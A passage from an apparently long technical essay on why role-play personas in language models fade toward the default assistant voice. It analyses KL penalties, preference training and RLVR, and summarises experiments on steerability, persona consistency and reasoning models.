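where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Say a model playing Lestat answers a mathematics question. It is correct and in character 57% of the time, correct in the assistant's voice 3% of the time, and wrong otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.6 and both kinds of correct answer have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.57 × 0.4 − 0.03 × 0.4, or about 0.22, so Lestat gains on the assistant although the reward is indifferent between them. What is already common becomes more common.

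This feedback helps the persona when a prompt has a well-established one, but otherwise it would reinforce whatever default the model already has. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages shrink and the drift slows, and developers stop training long before the limit. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate what happens in real training runs when they call collapse inevitable. They also say that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". With equal rewards, though, even a tiny penalty makes the reference model's 95% the optimum again, and dropping it removes the pull back toward 95%.

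### From the formula to a real training run

The formula gives the best model for each prompt separately, which requires that the model can adjust its behaviour on one prompt without affecting any other. In practice, all prompts share the same weights, and both the reward and the penalty are averages over the prompts in the training set.

If Lestat never appears among those prompts, the objective includes neither a reward gap for his replies nor a penalty for losing him. Whether the model keeps the persona then depends on how changes learned from ordinary requests carry over to a vampire role-play prompt. A strong penalty on ordinary prompts might limit that spillover by keeping the whole model close to its starting point, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

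Even when persona prompts appear in training, they can be too rare for anyone to notice a problem. If they make up 1% of the training set and the model falls from 95% to 11% on all of them, the divergence of 2.3 on those prompts adds only 0.023 to the overall average, which is what developers usually watch. Olmo 3's cap of ten appearances per role-play character left any one character with little direct influence on the reinforcement learning stage.

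Training also stops before the optimum. A model heading for 11% may still be at 60% when the developers end the run, so β alone isn't enough to work out where it stopped. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. At the same distance, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the measured reward but no better on the quality that the reward was meant to represent. Xiao and colleagues add that stopping early can't fully remove the bias, because the model is still moving toward a biased target.

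Early RLHF on language models adjusted β during training. Lambert describes a controller that raised β when the model had moved further than a chosen KL target and lowered it when the model hadn't moved far enough. In such a run, the KL target determines how far the model moves, and β is adjusted to meet it. With β = 0, a model doesn't necessarily keep moving away from the reference model. In one run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept improving. That agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point.

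A smaller discrepancy is that two developers who both report β = 0.05 may be applying somewhat different penalties. Training programs can't average over every possible reply, so they estimate the divergence from samples, and many clip extreme values to reduce noise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that this clipping changes the objective in a way that more data doesn't fix.

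For these reasons, the percentages in the table are better guides to direction and sensitivity than to exact rates. A real Lestat persona would not necessarily persist in 87% of replies.

### From one reply to a hundred

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied β and measured how long an assigned persona lasts over many turns. The nearest experiments, including those by Dierking and colleagues, vary training pressure and test steerability at a single point. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on whole dialogues and rewards consistency with the persona, but it compares this method with SFT and prompting rather than comparing different values of β.

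*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the same optimum holds when y is a whole sequence of steps and the reward applies to the sequence, so the formula extends to dialogues. If an assistant-style dialogue earns 0.5 more in total than an in-character one, its relative odds are multiplied by exp(0.5/β). If each of ten assistant-style replies earns 0.5 more, the odds of a fully assistant-like dialogue over a fully in-character one are multiplied by exp(5/β). But most of the preference training in the earlier sections compares replies to a given prompt, so for that training we have to apply the single-reply formula at every turn, with the conversation so far as part of the prompt.

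This seems at first to predict the wrong pattern. If the model has an 87% chance of staying in character as Lestat in each reply, and the replies are independent, it has only about a one in four chance of staying in character for ten replies. But slips would be as common in round 5 as in round 95. A constant rate therefore can't explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade.

The persona fades over a conversation if the reference model itself becomes less likely to stay in character. Suppose the reference model's share of in-character replies drops from 95% to 80% as the conversation grows and dilutes the instruction. With β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5 in the assistant's favour, the trained model's share drops from 87% to 60%, a loss of about 28 points compared with the reference model's 15. A modest reward gap could therefore turn a small, ordinary decline in the reference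 model into a conspicuous return to the assistant persona, even if training never included a long dialogue.

Researchers could test this by giving the same conversation to the trained model and its reference model and comparing the odds of an in-character reply at each round. If the reward gap doesn't change with length, the trained model's odds should be lower than the reference model's by the same factor throughout (2.72 in this example), and a larger β should bring that factor closer to 1. If the factor grows as the conversation gets longer, a fixed reward gap and a weak penalty can't be the whole explanation.

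## Experiments that vary training pressure directly

The theory predicts that a weaker KL penalty turns a small reward gap into a large change in behaviour. Testing this requires varying the penalty while keeping the model, data and reward fixed, which isn't possible by comparing released models. Dierking and colleagues have come closest to such a test. They trained models to favour one side of everyday disagreements about values, then measured how well the models could still take the other side when told to. Every test was a single question in a fresh conversation, so the results concern default collapse and steerability but don't directly measure persistence.

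### Training toward one side

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. For example, one is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The set covers six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism, and each action expresses one end, or pole, of a dimension. Both actions are reasonable, so a model has no safety reason to refuse either.

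For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, for twelve runs per set-up. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work and family. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They varied training pressure by changing the number of training steps, the weight of the KL penalty and, in RLHF, the share of preference labels they flipped (none, 25% or 45%).

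They measured three things:

- The default score is how often the model picks the trained answer when the prompt names no perspective.
- For steerability, the prompt describes one pole and orders the model to follow it "without exception". A question counts only if the model picks the matching answer for each pole in turn, so a model that always gives the trained answer scores 0 and one that guesses scores about 25%.
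- For recognition, the prompt describes a pole and asks which of the two answers fits it, whatever the model itself would choose.

### More steps

Llama-3.1 began with a steerability of 88%. After 48 SFT updates on one question each, about a tenth of one pass through the training questions, its steerability had fallen to 27%. After three passes it was 0.9%, and the model gave the trained answer by default on practically every question. The effect carried over to work and family questions, which were left out of the training. On these, the default score was 99% and steerability was 1%.

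How far training has to move a model seems to matter as well as how many steps it runs for. In the five dimensions where Llama started with a clear preference, steerability fell faster when training pushed against that preference than when it pushed the same way.

The models lost much less steerability when they answered in their own words. A judge model scored each answer on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side. When told to argue against their training, the Llama models scored 6.28 at the start, 4.89 after 1,314 updates and 5.12 at the end. At update 1,314, the same models were steerable on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. They almost always picked the trained option under either instruction, but their written answers still leaned toward the requested side. In GPT-4.1 mini, written steerability stayed high for most of the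 SFT run and dropped only at the last two checkpoints.

The written answers are a better guide to personas than the choices between A and B, because a model plays Lestat by writing. In the written answers, SFT on a completely one-sided signal weakened the opposing view considerably but did not erase it.

### A weaker penalty

The clearest evidence for the KL explanation comes from Dierking and colleagues' DPO experiments on GPT-4.1 mini. They trained on the same data for the same number of steps with β at 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 (converted from the 1/β values they report). The default collapsed almost completely at all four settings, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest KL penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% with the weakest (β = 0.05).

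With β at 2, the model gave the trained answer almost every time by default but could still switch when told to, so a model can have a narrow default without losing steerability. But Slocum and colleagues describe the usual range for β as 0.01 to 0.1, and 2 is twenty times the top of that range. Of the four settings, only the one that did the most damage falls inside it.

The RLHF runs on Llama covered a wider span, from 0.2 to 0.001. The table shows the final models trained on unanimous preferences.

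| β | Trained answer by default | Probability on the letters A and B | Usable written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 36% | 91% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 29% | 87% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 41% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% | 67% |

The default shifts roughly as the theory predicts, and most of the change happens within the usual range. This also fits an earlier finding by Perez et al. (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, that models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration.

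Two of the runs allow a rough check of the formula, in which the reward gap divided by β determines how far the odds move. Llama initially favoured questioning authority over deferring to it. In the run that rewarded deference, the median reward gap was 0.42, and the default switched once β fell to 0.02. Llama also initially favoured cooperation over competition. In the run that rewarded competition, the gap was only 0.08, and the default switched only at β values of 0.005 and 0.002. At the last setting before each switch, the gap divided by β was about 8. A gap one-fifth the size therefore needed a β four or five times smaller, which is about what the formula predicts. These are only two runs, and the researchers trained each configuration once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary on a repeat.

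Multiple-choice steerability also fell at every penalty, and it fell faster when the penalty was weaker. In written answers, the loss followed the number of steps rather than the weakness of the penalty. After 48 updates, every run still scored about 6 out of 7 on following a requested perspective. By the end, all of them had dropped to between 4.3 and 5.5, and runs with stronger penalties generally scored lower (4.31 at β = 0.1, compared with 5.38 at β = 0.001).

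That looks bad for the first explanation, but I'd put much of it down to how this experiment applied the penalty.

 

In ordinary RLHF, the penalty covers everything the model writes. Dierking and colleagues calculated it over only the two listed answers, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The penalty therefore discouraged changes in the balance between the two answers, but the model could shift probability to any other text without being penalized. Llama evidently did so. Before training, it put more than 90% of its probability on the letters A and B when asked for one of them, and after training at β = 0.1 it put 13% there. A penalty on whole replies might have protected the written answers better, but we can't tell from this experiment. The scores for written answers also leave out unusable answers, which made up about a third of the total in some runs.

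At β = 0.001, the default score was 92% with unanimous labels and 93% with a quarter of them flipped, because the reward model still learned the majority view and applied it to nearly every question. With 45% flipped, the score dropped to 70%. The reward gaps were then tiny, around 0.01 or less, and the reward model scored the majority's answer higher on only about 68% of the training questions. Because the penalty was so weak, the trained model largely reproduced the reward model's rankings, including the wrong ones.

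### "Can't" or "won't"

A model that fails to take the opposing side may be unable to identify the answer that side calls for, or it may identify that answer and still give the trained one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and the recognition questions are meant to separate them. The failure is a "won't" if the model recognises the right answers but doesn't give them when steered, and a "can't" if it neither recognises nor gives them.

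Most failures were "can't" failures. In the Llama SFT runs, recognition fell from 76% to 11% as steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed.

The researchers then trained these final models only on recognition questions. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, although this training never required the models to adopt a perspective. The default stayed at 90%. Written steerability also recovered, reaching 6.63, higher than before any of the training. However, in one of the twelve runs the default fell to 35%, and in another only 21% of the written answers were usable.

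The models may not have lost the ability to recognise the opposing view. During SFT, the right answer never depended on an instruction about perspective, so a model could learn to pick the trained option whatever else the prompt asked. That habit would produce wrong answers to recognition questions too. It would also explain why the same models could still argue for the other side in writing, and why a little further training fixed the problem. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

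The second dataset also complicates the diagnosis. It used survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. On the political questions, SFT toward one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, so there is better evidence that the training works than for the proposed explanation of why it works.

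### From values to characters

The experiment shows that more training pressure toward one perspective can make a model worse at adopting another, even when firmly prompted to do so. Applying this result to an assistant persona requires several further inferences.

The perspectives in these experiments are sets of values rather than ways of speaking. A model could argue for collectivism in the tone of a helpful assistant, and a model playing Lestat might lose his accent but keep his opinions. The training signal was also deliberately one-sided, whereas real post-training mixes many aims and includes some role-play and plenty of instructions that the model has to follow. GPT-4.1 mini, which supplied the DPO result, was already a finished chat model, so its runs show the effect of further training rather than of the first round of post-training on a pretrained model.

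The steering instruction also came immediately before a single question, so the experiment can't show whether partial damage would make a persona fade later in a conversation, as personas did in the long dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied.

### When the instruction makes no difference

If the harm comes from training examples in which the model can ignore the instruction, ordinary instruction tuning might cause some of it too. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found a similar pattern with facts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on common instruction-tuning datasets. Repeatedly during training, they gave each model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining and checked whether its answer followed the passage.

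In Llama 2, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began, so a developer tracking only those scores would have missed it.

One of the tests is fairly close to a persona instruction, because it asks the model to go against a habit. The model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". Its success rate rose from 40% to 70%, peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, and then declined.

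Goyal and colleagues explain this with two kinds of training example. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model has to use the passage to answer a question about her, but if it says the same of Einstein, the model can answer from memory. Early in training, the Emmy examples produce the larger errors and train the model to use the passage. Once it does, most of the remaining improvement comes from the Einstein examples. Memory works just as well for those, so the model shifts back toward relying on it.

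A persona instruction could fall into either group. "You are a friendly cook", followed by a request for a recipe, hardly changes what an assistant would write, while "You are Lestat" changes nearly all of it. If most instructions in the training data resemble the first, longer training might teach a model to rely on its default. This is speculation, since the study used older models and tested facts, but it suggests that more training need not always shift steerability in the same direction. Llama-3.1 was already 88% steerable when Dierking and colleagues started, so they may have missed an earlier rise and seen only the decline.

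### Personas under further training

Other studies test personas directly, but they compare a few versions of a model and don't vary training pressure in small steps. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, examined how narrow training with no persona content affects personas. They fine-tuned four chat models on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated prompts, and on secure code as a control. Each model then answered 30 questions about morality ten times as each of 100 personas.

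The consistency score is the inverse of how much a persona's answers to the same question vary. It fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code. A 60% fall means the spread of answers became two and a half times as large. Most of the inconsistent answers after secure code moved by only one point on the six-point scale, so the personas' answers became less steady without changing substantially. GPT-4o still made no mistakes on a simple lookup task, which rules out a general failure to follow instructions in that model.

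In a further test, training two Qwen models on good medical advice with a lower learning rate and larger batches reduced consistency by only 26%. The gentler training may explain the smaller drop, but the data had changed too. Either way, training on ordinary material can disturb personas that never appear in it. Costa and Vicente didn't measure whether the answers moved toward the default assistant's, so the drop in consistency doesn't show that the personas reverted to it.

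In one study, training a model on role-play made its personas, as a group, resemble fewer real people. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave models 1,144 detailed personas and a personality questionnaire, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people. Their coverage score is the share of real people whose answers are close to those of at least one simulated persona. It was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, 0.56 after SFT on role-play and 0.38 for a version that had also been through reinforcement learning. The personas still matched their assigned traits about as well as before (0.94, 0.92 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect rank correlation).

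In Llama-3.1-8B, role-play training lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and fidelity from 0.92 to 0.80. The trained model chose "3", the neutral option, 84% of the time. But it gave the most varied answers of all the models on a set of moral dilemmas, so the damage was specific to the task. These results also come from single answers by models that were already post-trained.

The Olmo 3 models can be compared across stages of ordinary post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version, Clark reports steering scores of 1.8 after SFT, 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end of post-training. This decline is well within the variation between repeated runs.

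*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) provides more informative numbers, from 18-turn conversations. Jun, Choi and colleagues had Olmo 3.1 32B play scenes with three characters each, once after SFT and once after DPO, and a judge model scored the results. A scene counts as immoral if at least two of its three characters are immoral.

| Score | Moral scenes, SFT | Moral scenes, DPO | Immoral scenes, SFT | Immoral scenes, DPO |
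|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 10.78 | 13.53 | 6.02 | 6.32 |
| Fidelity to the character | 15.88 | 16.67 | 13.44 | 7.01 |
| Quality of the story | 32.45 | 46.08 | 26.66 | 39.95 |
| Average | 19.70 | 25.42 | 15.37 | 17.79 |

DPO improved the average in both kinds of scene, mainly because the stories got better. But fidelity fell by almost half in the immoral scenes and rose slightly in the moral ones. The drop was in the characters whose behaviour conflicts most with what raters usually reward, as the reward-gap account would predict. If preference training weakened every character equally, fidelity should have fallen in both kinds of scene.

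Safety training is meant to discourage some of a villain's behaviour, so a villain is a poor proxy for a blunt critic or a Socratic tutor. A developer who looked only at the average scores would miss the problem and conclude that DPO had made the model better at playing villains. Because the judge scored each scene as a whole, the scores can't distinguish a villain who starts out menacing and becomes helpful by the twelfth turn from one who was mild throughout.

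## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Dierking and colleagues deliberately rewarded one side of each disagreement. By contrast, if reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the final answer, a correct solution in Lestat's voice gets the same reward as one in a textbook's. The training can still change a model's voice, because some ways of speaking lead to correct answers more often than others. Most of the evidence comes from single replies, so it concerns steerability rather than persistence.

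### How an answer check can favour a voice

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe RLVR as a filter on styles. In their simplified model, a language model settles on a style and then reasons in it, and a persona prompt affects only the choice of style. Combining this with the KL-penalized optimum gives:

new share of a style ∝ old share × [1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × μ]

Here μ is the probability that the reference model answers correctly when it writes in that style, and ∝ means that the shares still need rescaling to add up to 1. Before rescaling, training multiplies the probability of each correct reply by exp(1/β) and leaves the probability of each wrong reply unchanged. The bracket is the style's average boost, which is larger for styles in which the reference model answers correctly more often.

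Suppose a model is told to be a kindergartener. It writes 80% of its solutions to a maths problem in a childlike voice and 20% in a textbook voice, and 90% of the textbook solutions are right. The table shows the share of solutions in the childlike voice after training, depending on how often the childlike solutions were right before training.

| β | Right 90% of the time | Right 30% of the time | Never right |
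|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 63% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 57% | 0.02% |

In the middle column, the textbook voice is three times as reliable, yet the childlike share levels off at 57% as the penalty weakens. The reward gap in the earlier KL example had a much larger effect, cutting Lestat's share from 95% to 11% at β = 0.1, because every in-character reply received a lower reward. Here a correct childlike solution receives full reward, so training can raise the reward by making the childlike persona better at maths instead of replacing it. At β = 0.1, the remaining childlike solutions are correct more than 99.9% of the time.

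That improvement makes the five-year-old persona less convincing, because a real five-year-old couldn't reliably solve hard problems. A strictly faithful kindergartener would say that the problem is too difficult, so it would never be right and would belong in the last column. The Lestat persona is affected less, because a vampire can plausibly do arithmetic.

Oh and colleagues call the split between style and reasoning a modelling assumption. The assumption is less plausible for the kindergartener, because being five affects what a speaker knows as well as how they talk. Standard RLVR prompts contain no persona, so the model learns the filter on its ordinary styles. Oh and colleagues argue that a persona prompt then pushes the model toward styles for which training never calibrated the filter.

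### When training narrows a model further

Real training can go well beyond what the filter predicts. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included worked solutions in three recognisable formats, two based on code and one in ordinary prose. They then trained the models on school maths problems using RLVR. The models quickly came to favour a single format. In one run, a model was using one code format almost exclusively before it finished its first pass through the questions.

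The format that became dominant was usually the most accurate one, as the filter would predict. One model started with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and switched to the second, which was generally more accurate. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model started from a similar mixture, settled on the less accurate first format, and ended with lower accuracy. The filter doesn't explain this result, since it favours whichever format is more likely to give a correct answer.

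Reinforcement learning also reduced variation that had no bearing on correctness. A model pretrained on a single format at first mixed different kinds of quotation marks in its code, then gradually settled on one. This looks more like the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which what is already common becomes more common. An assistant's stock phrases could spread in the same way, although Zhao and colleagues studied only mathematical solutions.

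Raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the prose solutions at about the same accuracy. Removing the penalty also left performance about the same, which helps explain why some current recipes, including those for Olmo 3 and GLM-5, drop it. A developer who tracks accuracy sees little harm in dropping the penalty, because accuracy doesn't measure the loss of alternative solutions.

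However, reinforcement learning doesn't have to limit a model to one manner. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen chat model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forward from the start or backward from the result. Each method suited one type of puzzle, but after SFT the model chose between them at random. After reinforcement learning, it matched the method to the puzzle and solved at least 95% of each type. When 90% of the training puzzles suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the model's solutions used that method.

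Models that had learned only one method never learned the other. This fits a common view, summarised in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing behaviours more likely. If that holds for characters too, RLVR is unlikely to restore a persona that SFT has erased.

The puzzle result also suggests that a model could keep several voices if its training prompts indicated which one to use. The analogy is imperfect because each method earned more reward on its own type of puzzle, whereas a maths checker gives no extra reward for sounding like Lestat when the prompt asks for him.

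### Comparing released models

Oh and colleagues first looked for the effect in released chat models. They compared Qwen3, whose largest models went through RLVR, with Llama 3, which had none, and Gemma 3, which had a mixture of rewards. Each model attempted MATH500, a set of competition math problems, under 16 personas that included a physics professor, a carpenter and someone "dumb and lazy". The researchers divided each model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best.

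This stability score was 0.96 for Qwen3 8B, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for Gemma 3 12B. A high score is desirable for users who want correct answers regardless of the prompt. But it is weak evidence about the persona itself, because a model could score 1 by ignoring every persona or by playing each one vividly while giving the same answers.

To test the persona directly, the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B to act as a kindergartener who had just learned their numbers. A judge model compared pairs of their MATH500 solutions and picked the more childlike one. It picked Llama's solution in 50.2% of pairs and Qwen's in 33.0%, and rated the rest as ties.

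Both comparisons are correlational, because the families also differ in pretraining, other post-training and size. Of the Qwen3 models in the test, only the 32B version went through RLVR. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the smaller ones learned their abilities from the largest models, so their stability is at best an indirect effect of RLVR.

The models' difference in ability also confounds the comparison. Under most personas, Llama 3.1 8B solved about 44% of the problems and Qwen3 32B about 82%. A kindergartener shouldn't be able to solve competition problems, so the weaker model has an advantage at sounding like one.

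### Training runs from the same checkpoint

The stronger evidence comes from training runs that all started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the same school maths problems. SFT made three passes through the dataset's own solutions, while RLVR made one pass through the problems, with eight attempts at each. In the persona-mixed versions, the system prompt for each problem included a randomly chosen persona.

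Oh and colleagues then tested the models on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark in which judge models grade answers from 1 to 5. The "consistency" criterion covers whether the model keeps its assigned identity when asked about it, and "linguistic habits" covers tone, jargon and style.

| Training | Consistency | Linguistic habits | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.19 | 2.44 | 42.5% |
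| SFT | 2.53 | 2.31 | 34.6% |
| SFT, personas in prompts, plain solutions | 2.88 | 2.41 | 34.2% |
| SFT, personas in prompts, solutions rewritten in character | 3.31 | 2.25 | 37.4% |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 2.13 | 46.8% |
| RLVR, personas in prompts | 3.41 | 2.44 | 47.1% |

Plain SFT reduced consistency much more than plain RLVR did (0.66 points against 0.13). Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern for diversity in Olmo 3, where SFT caused most of the loss in the reasoning model. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation for forgetting probably applies here, since the SFT solutions were dry and came from another source, while RLVR reinforced the model's own solutions.

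Adding personas to the RLVR prompts raised consistency above its starting level instead of lowering it, even though the reward still depended only on the answer. None of the 25 training personas, which included a grandmother, a conspiracy theorist and Harry Potter, appeared in the test, so the benefit carried over to new characters.

The training prompts probably made the difference because the model now wrote some of its attempts in character, and training reinforced the ones that reached the right answer. The KL penalty also applied to persona prompts for the first time, so it could discourage the model from abandoning a character. It is hard to judge how much the penalty contributed because Oh and colleagues don't report β.

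The filter formula doesn't predict this recovery. Under the formula, training still favours whichever style is more accurate when the prompt includes a persona, so the childlike share in the worked example would fall. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only tasks whose answers don't depend on the persona, and that it doesn't predict the PersonaGym results.

The linguistic habits column fits the filter better. RLVR lowered this score more than SFT did (0.31 points against 0.13), and mixing in personas restored the original score. Training against an answer check may weaken a character's voice more than its identity, so a model playing a carpenter might still say it is a carpenter but talk like a maths tutor.

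Further runs, in which the starting model imitated a larger model's solutions, showed a similar split. Consistency was 3.12 after imitating Qwen3 32B and 2.72 after imitating Llama 70B, although only Qwen had been through RLVR. The order reversed for linguistic habits, which scored 2.19 with Qwen and 2.31 with Llama.

These differences need some caution because each score may average only 32 grades. Every PersonaGym score in the study is a multiple of 1/32, allowing for rounding, as it would be if two judges each gave one whole-number grade to each of 16 personas. If so, plain RLVR lost a total of 4 points of consistency across the 32 grades, which could easily be chance, while SFT lost 21 and persona-mixed RLVR scored 11 points higher than plain RLVR.

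SFT with personas in the prompts but plain solutions also preserved more consistency than ordinary SFT, which is surprising because it trains the model to give the same dry solution whatever the persona. Rewriting the solutions in character raised consistency further, to 3.31, so the harm from SFT depended heavily on the style of the example replies.

One problem, finding the distance between two points on a grid while playing a kindergartener, shows the trade-off between staying in character and answering accurately. The starting model said that its teacher had only taught it numbers up to 10. The model after SFT calculated the right answer but didn't sound like a child at all. After plain RLVR, the model began with the same remark about its teacher, then counted steps along a number line and used the Pythagorean theorem as "a secret code", but it failed to simplify the result. The persona-mixed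 version gave the right answer and credited a friend with the hard part.

All of these runs added a small amount of maths training to a finished chat model, so the proportions could differ in the much larger first round of post-training.

### Thinking before speaking in character

Models with reasoning training usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. If such a model plays a character badly, the cause could be the training, which changed its weights, or the written reasoning, which puts a page of analysis right before the reply.

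Early results were discouraging. In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (February 2025), Feng, Dou and Kong tested 17 models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four of six role-play benchmarks and raise them on the other two. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally did poorly. Ordinary models did worse after being retrained on R1's outputs.

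Feng and colleagues examined a sample of failures by one small Qwen model and suggested that it failed because it divided its attention between analysing and acting, and because its formal reasoning style carried over into the character's lines. The carry-over would be a form of reversion to the assistant persona if the assistant also uses that formal style, but the benchmarks measured only role-play quality.

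Later models make it easier to isolate the effect of thinking, because many allow it to be turned on or off. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains that the two modes use the same weights. To turn thinking off, the prompt template supplies an empty reasoning block, and the model goes straight to its answer. Any difference between the modes therefore arises during inference.

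In *FURINA*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this switch to test models in group conversations with characters from books. The models played established characters and new ones written for the test. A reply earned points only if a judge rated it at least as good as GPT-4.1's. The table gives the English scores out of 100, with thinking off and then on.

| Model | Established characters | New characters |
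|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.5, 17.0 | 13.4, 10.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.8, 32.8 | 12.4, 21.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4, 37.6 | 20.9, 25.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.8, 42.0 | 31.2, 30.5 |

Thinking almost doubled Qwen3 32B's score for established characters, which contradicts the idea that reasoning is generally bad for role-play. But it helped less with new characters and lowered the smallest model's score. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws more on what a model already knows about a character than on the description in the prompt. In their Chinese tests, thinking also made all the Qwen3 models contradict established facts or the context more often. Both results matter for custom personas because these often exist only in the prompt.

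*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that thinking had almost no effect on how faithfully models portrayed characters. It compared seven models with thinking on and off, using characters that ranged from moral paragons to villains. Average fidelity was 3.23 in both modes for paragons and fell from 2.59 to 2.57 for villains. The largest change at any moral level was 0.05, far smaller than the gap between paragons and villains. The effect of thinking evidently depends on the model and the character, and the 2025 warning against reasoning models no longer holds as a general rule.

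Researchers have also tried making the reasoning itself fit the role (*Thinking in Character*, 2025) and rewarding role-play directly (*Character-R1*, 2026).

Comparing outputs with the switch on and off can't isolate what reasoning training did to the weights, since both modes share them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of models that invent or misuse software tools, shows how to separate the effect of the reward from that of writing out reasoning. It trained two copies of a model with the same data and reward, but required only one to write out its reasoning before acting. Most of the increase in tool errors appeared in that copy. To study personas, researchers could train a similar pair on maths and then ask both models to play Lestat. The likely cause would be the reward if both lost his voice equally, or the habit of reasoning first if only the reasoning copy lost it.

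### Reasoning models in long conversations

There is much less evidence on whether reasoning training affects how long a persona lasts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models in hundred-round dialogues, and three of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Llama-Nemotron models) came from reasoning-focused families. Fidelity fell significantly even in the largest models tested, so reasoning training doesn't reliably prevent a persona from fading. The study didn't compare models with thinking on and off, or the same model before and after RLVR, so we can't tell from it whether the training sped up or slowed the fading.

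Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't seem to fix a model firmly in its default persona. Qwen3 32B had been through RLVR and was still among the models that drifted from it in *The Assistant Axis*. The result might be different for an assigned persona.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) tested Gemma 4 in multi-turn dialogues with thinking switched on and off. Thinking reduced the paper's measure of drift by about 0.4 on a long-context test. The benchmark's subjective scores, including one for persona alignment, barely changed, and the researchers attribute the benefit to better tracking of facts and of the user's intentions. A model could remember everything a user has said and still stop sounding like the character it was asked to play.

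In principle, thinking before each reply could either strengthen or weaken a persona over a hundred rounds. If the model restates the persona each time, the original instruction might be diluted less. But if it plans each reply in the assistant's voice, every round puts more of that voice next to the character's lines.

Like a fixed reward gap, the filter does not by itself explain why a persona would fade over time. It does suggest that a persona should be weaker when the user asks for a checkable answer than when they ask about the character's childhood. Personas did fade faster in task dialogues, but the demands of the tasks could explain that without RLVR. A fairer test would ask the same maths questions at several points in a long interview, using checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The filter should produce a gap between the two checkpoints from the first question, but it could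 not by itself explain a gap that widened as the interview went on.

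## Uniform training data or strong optimization

When Oh and colleagues trained a chat model on school maths, SFT reduced its persona consistency more than RLVR did. SFT has no reward and no KL penalty, so a weak penalty can't explain that loss. Uniform training data could, because a model trained to imitate replies in a single voice will learn that voice without a reward. The evidence on this question comes from single replies, and most of it concerns default collapse, so it is only indirect evidence of how long an assigned persona lasts.

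### What imitation does to a mixture of voices

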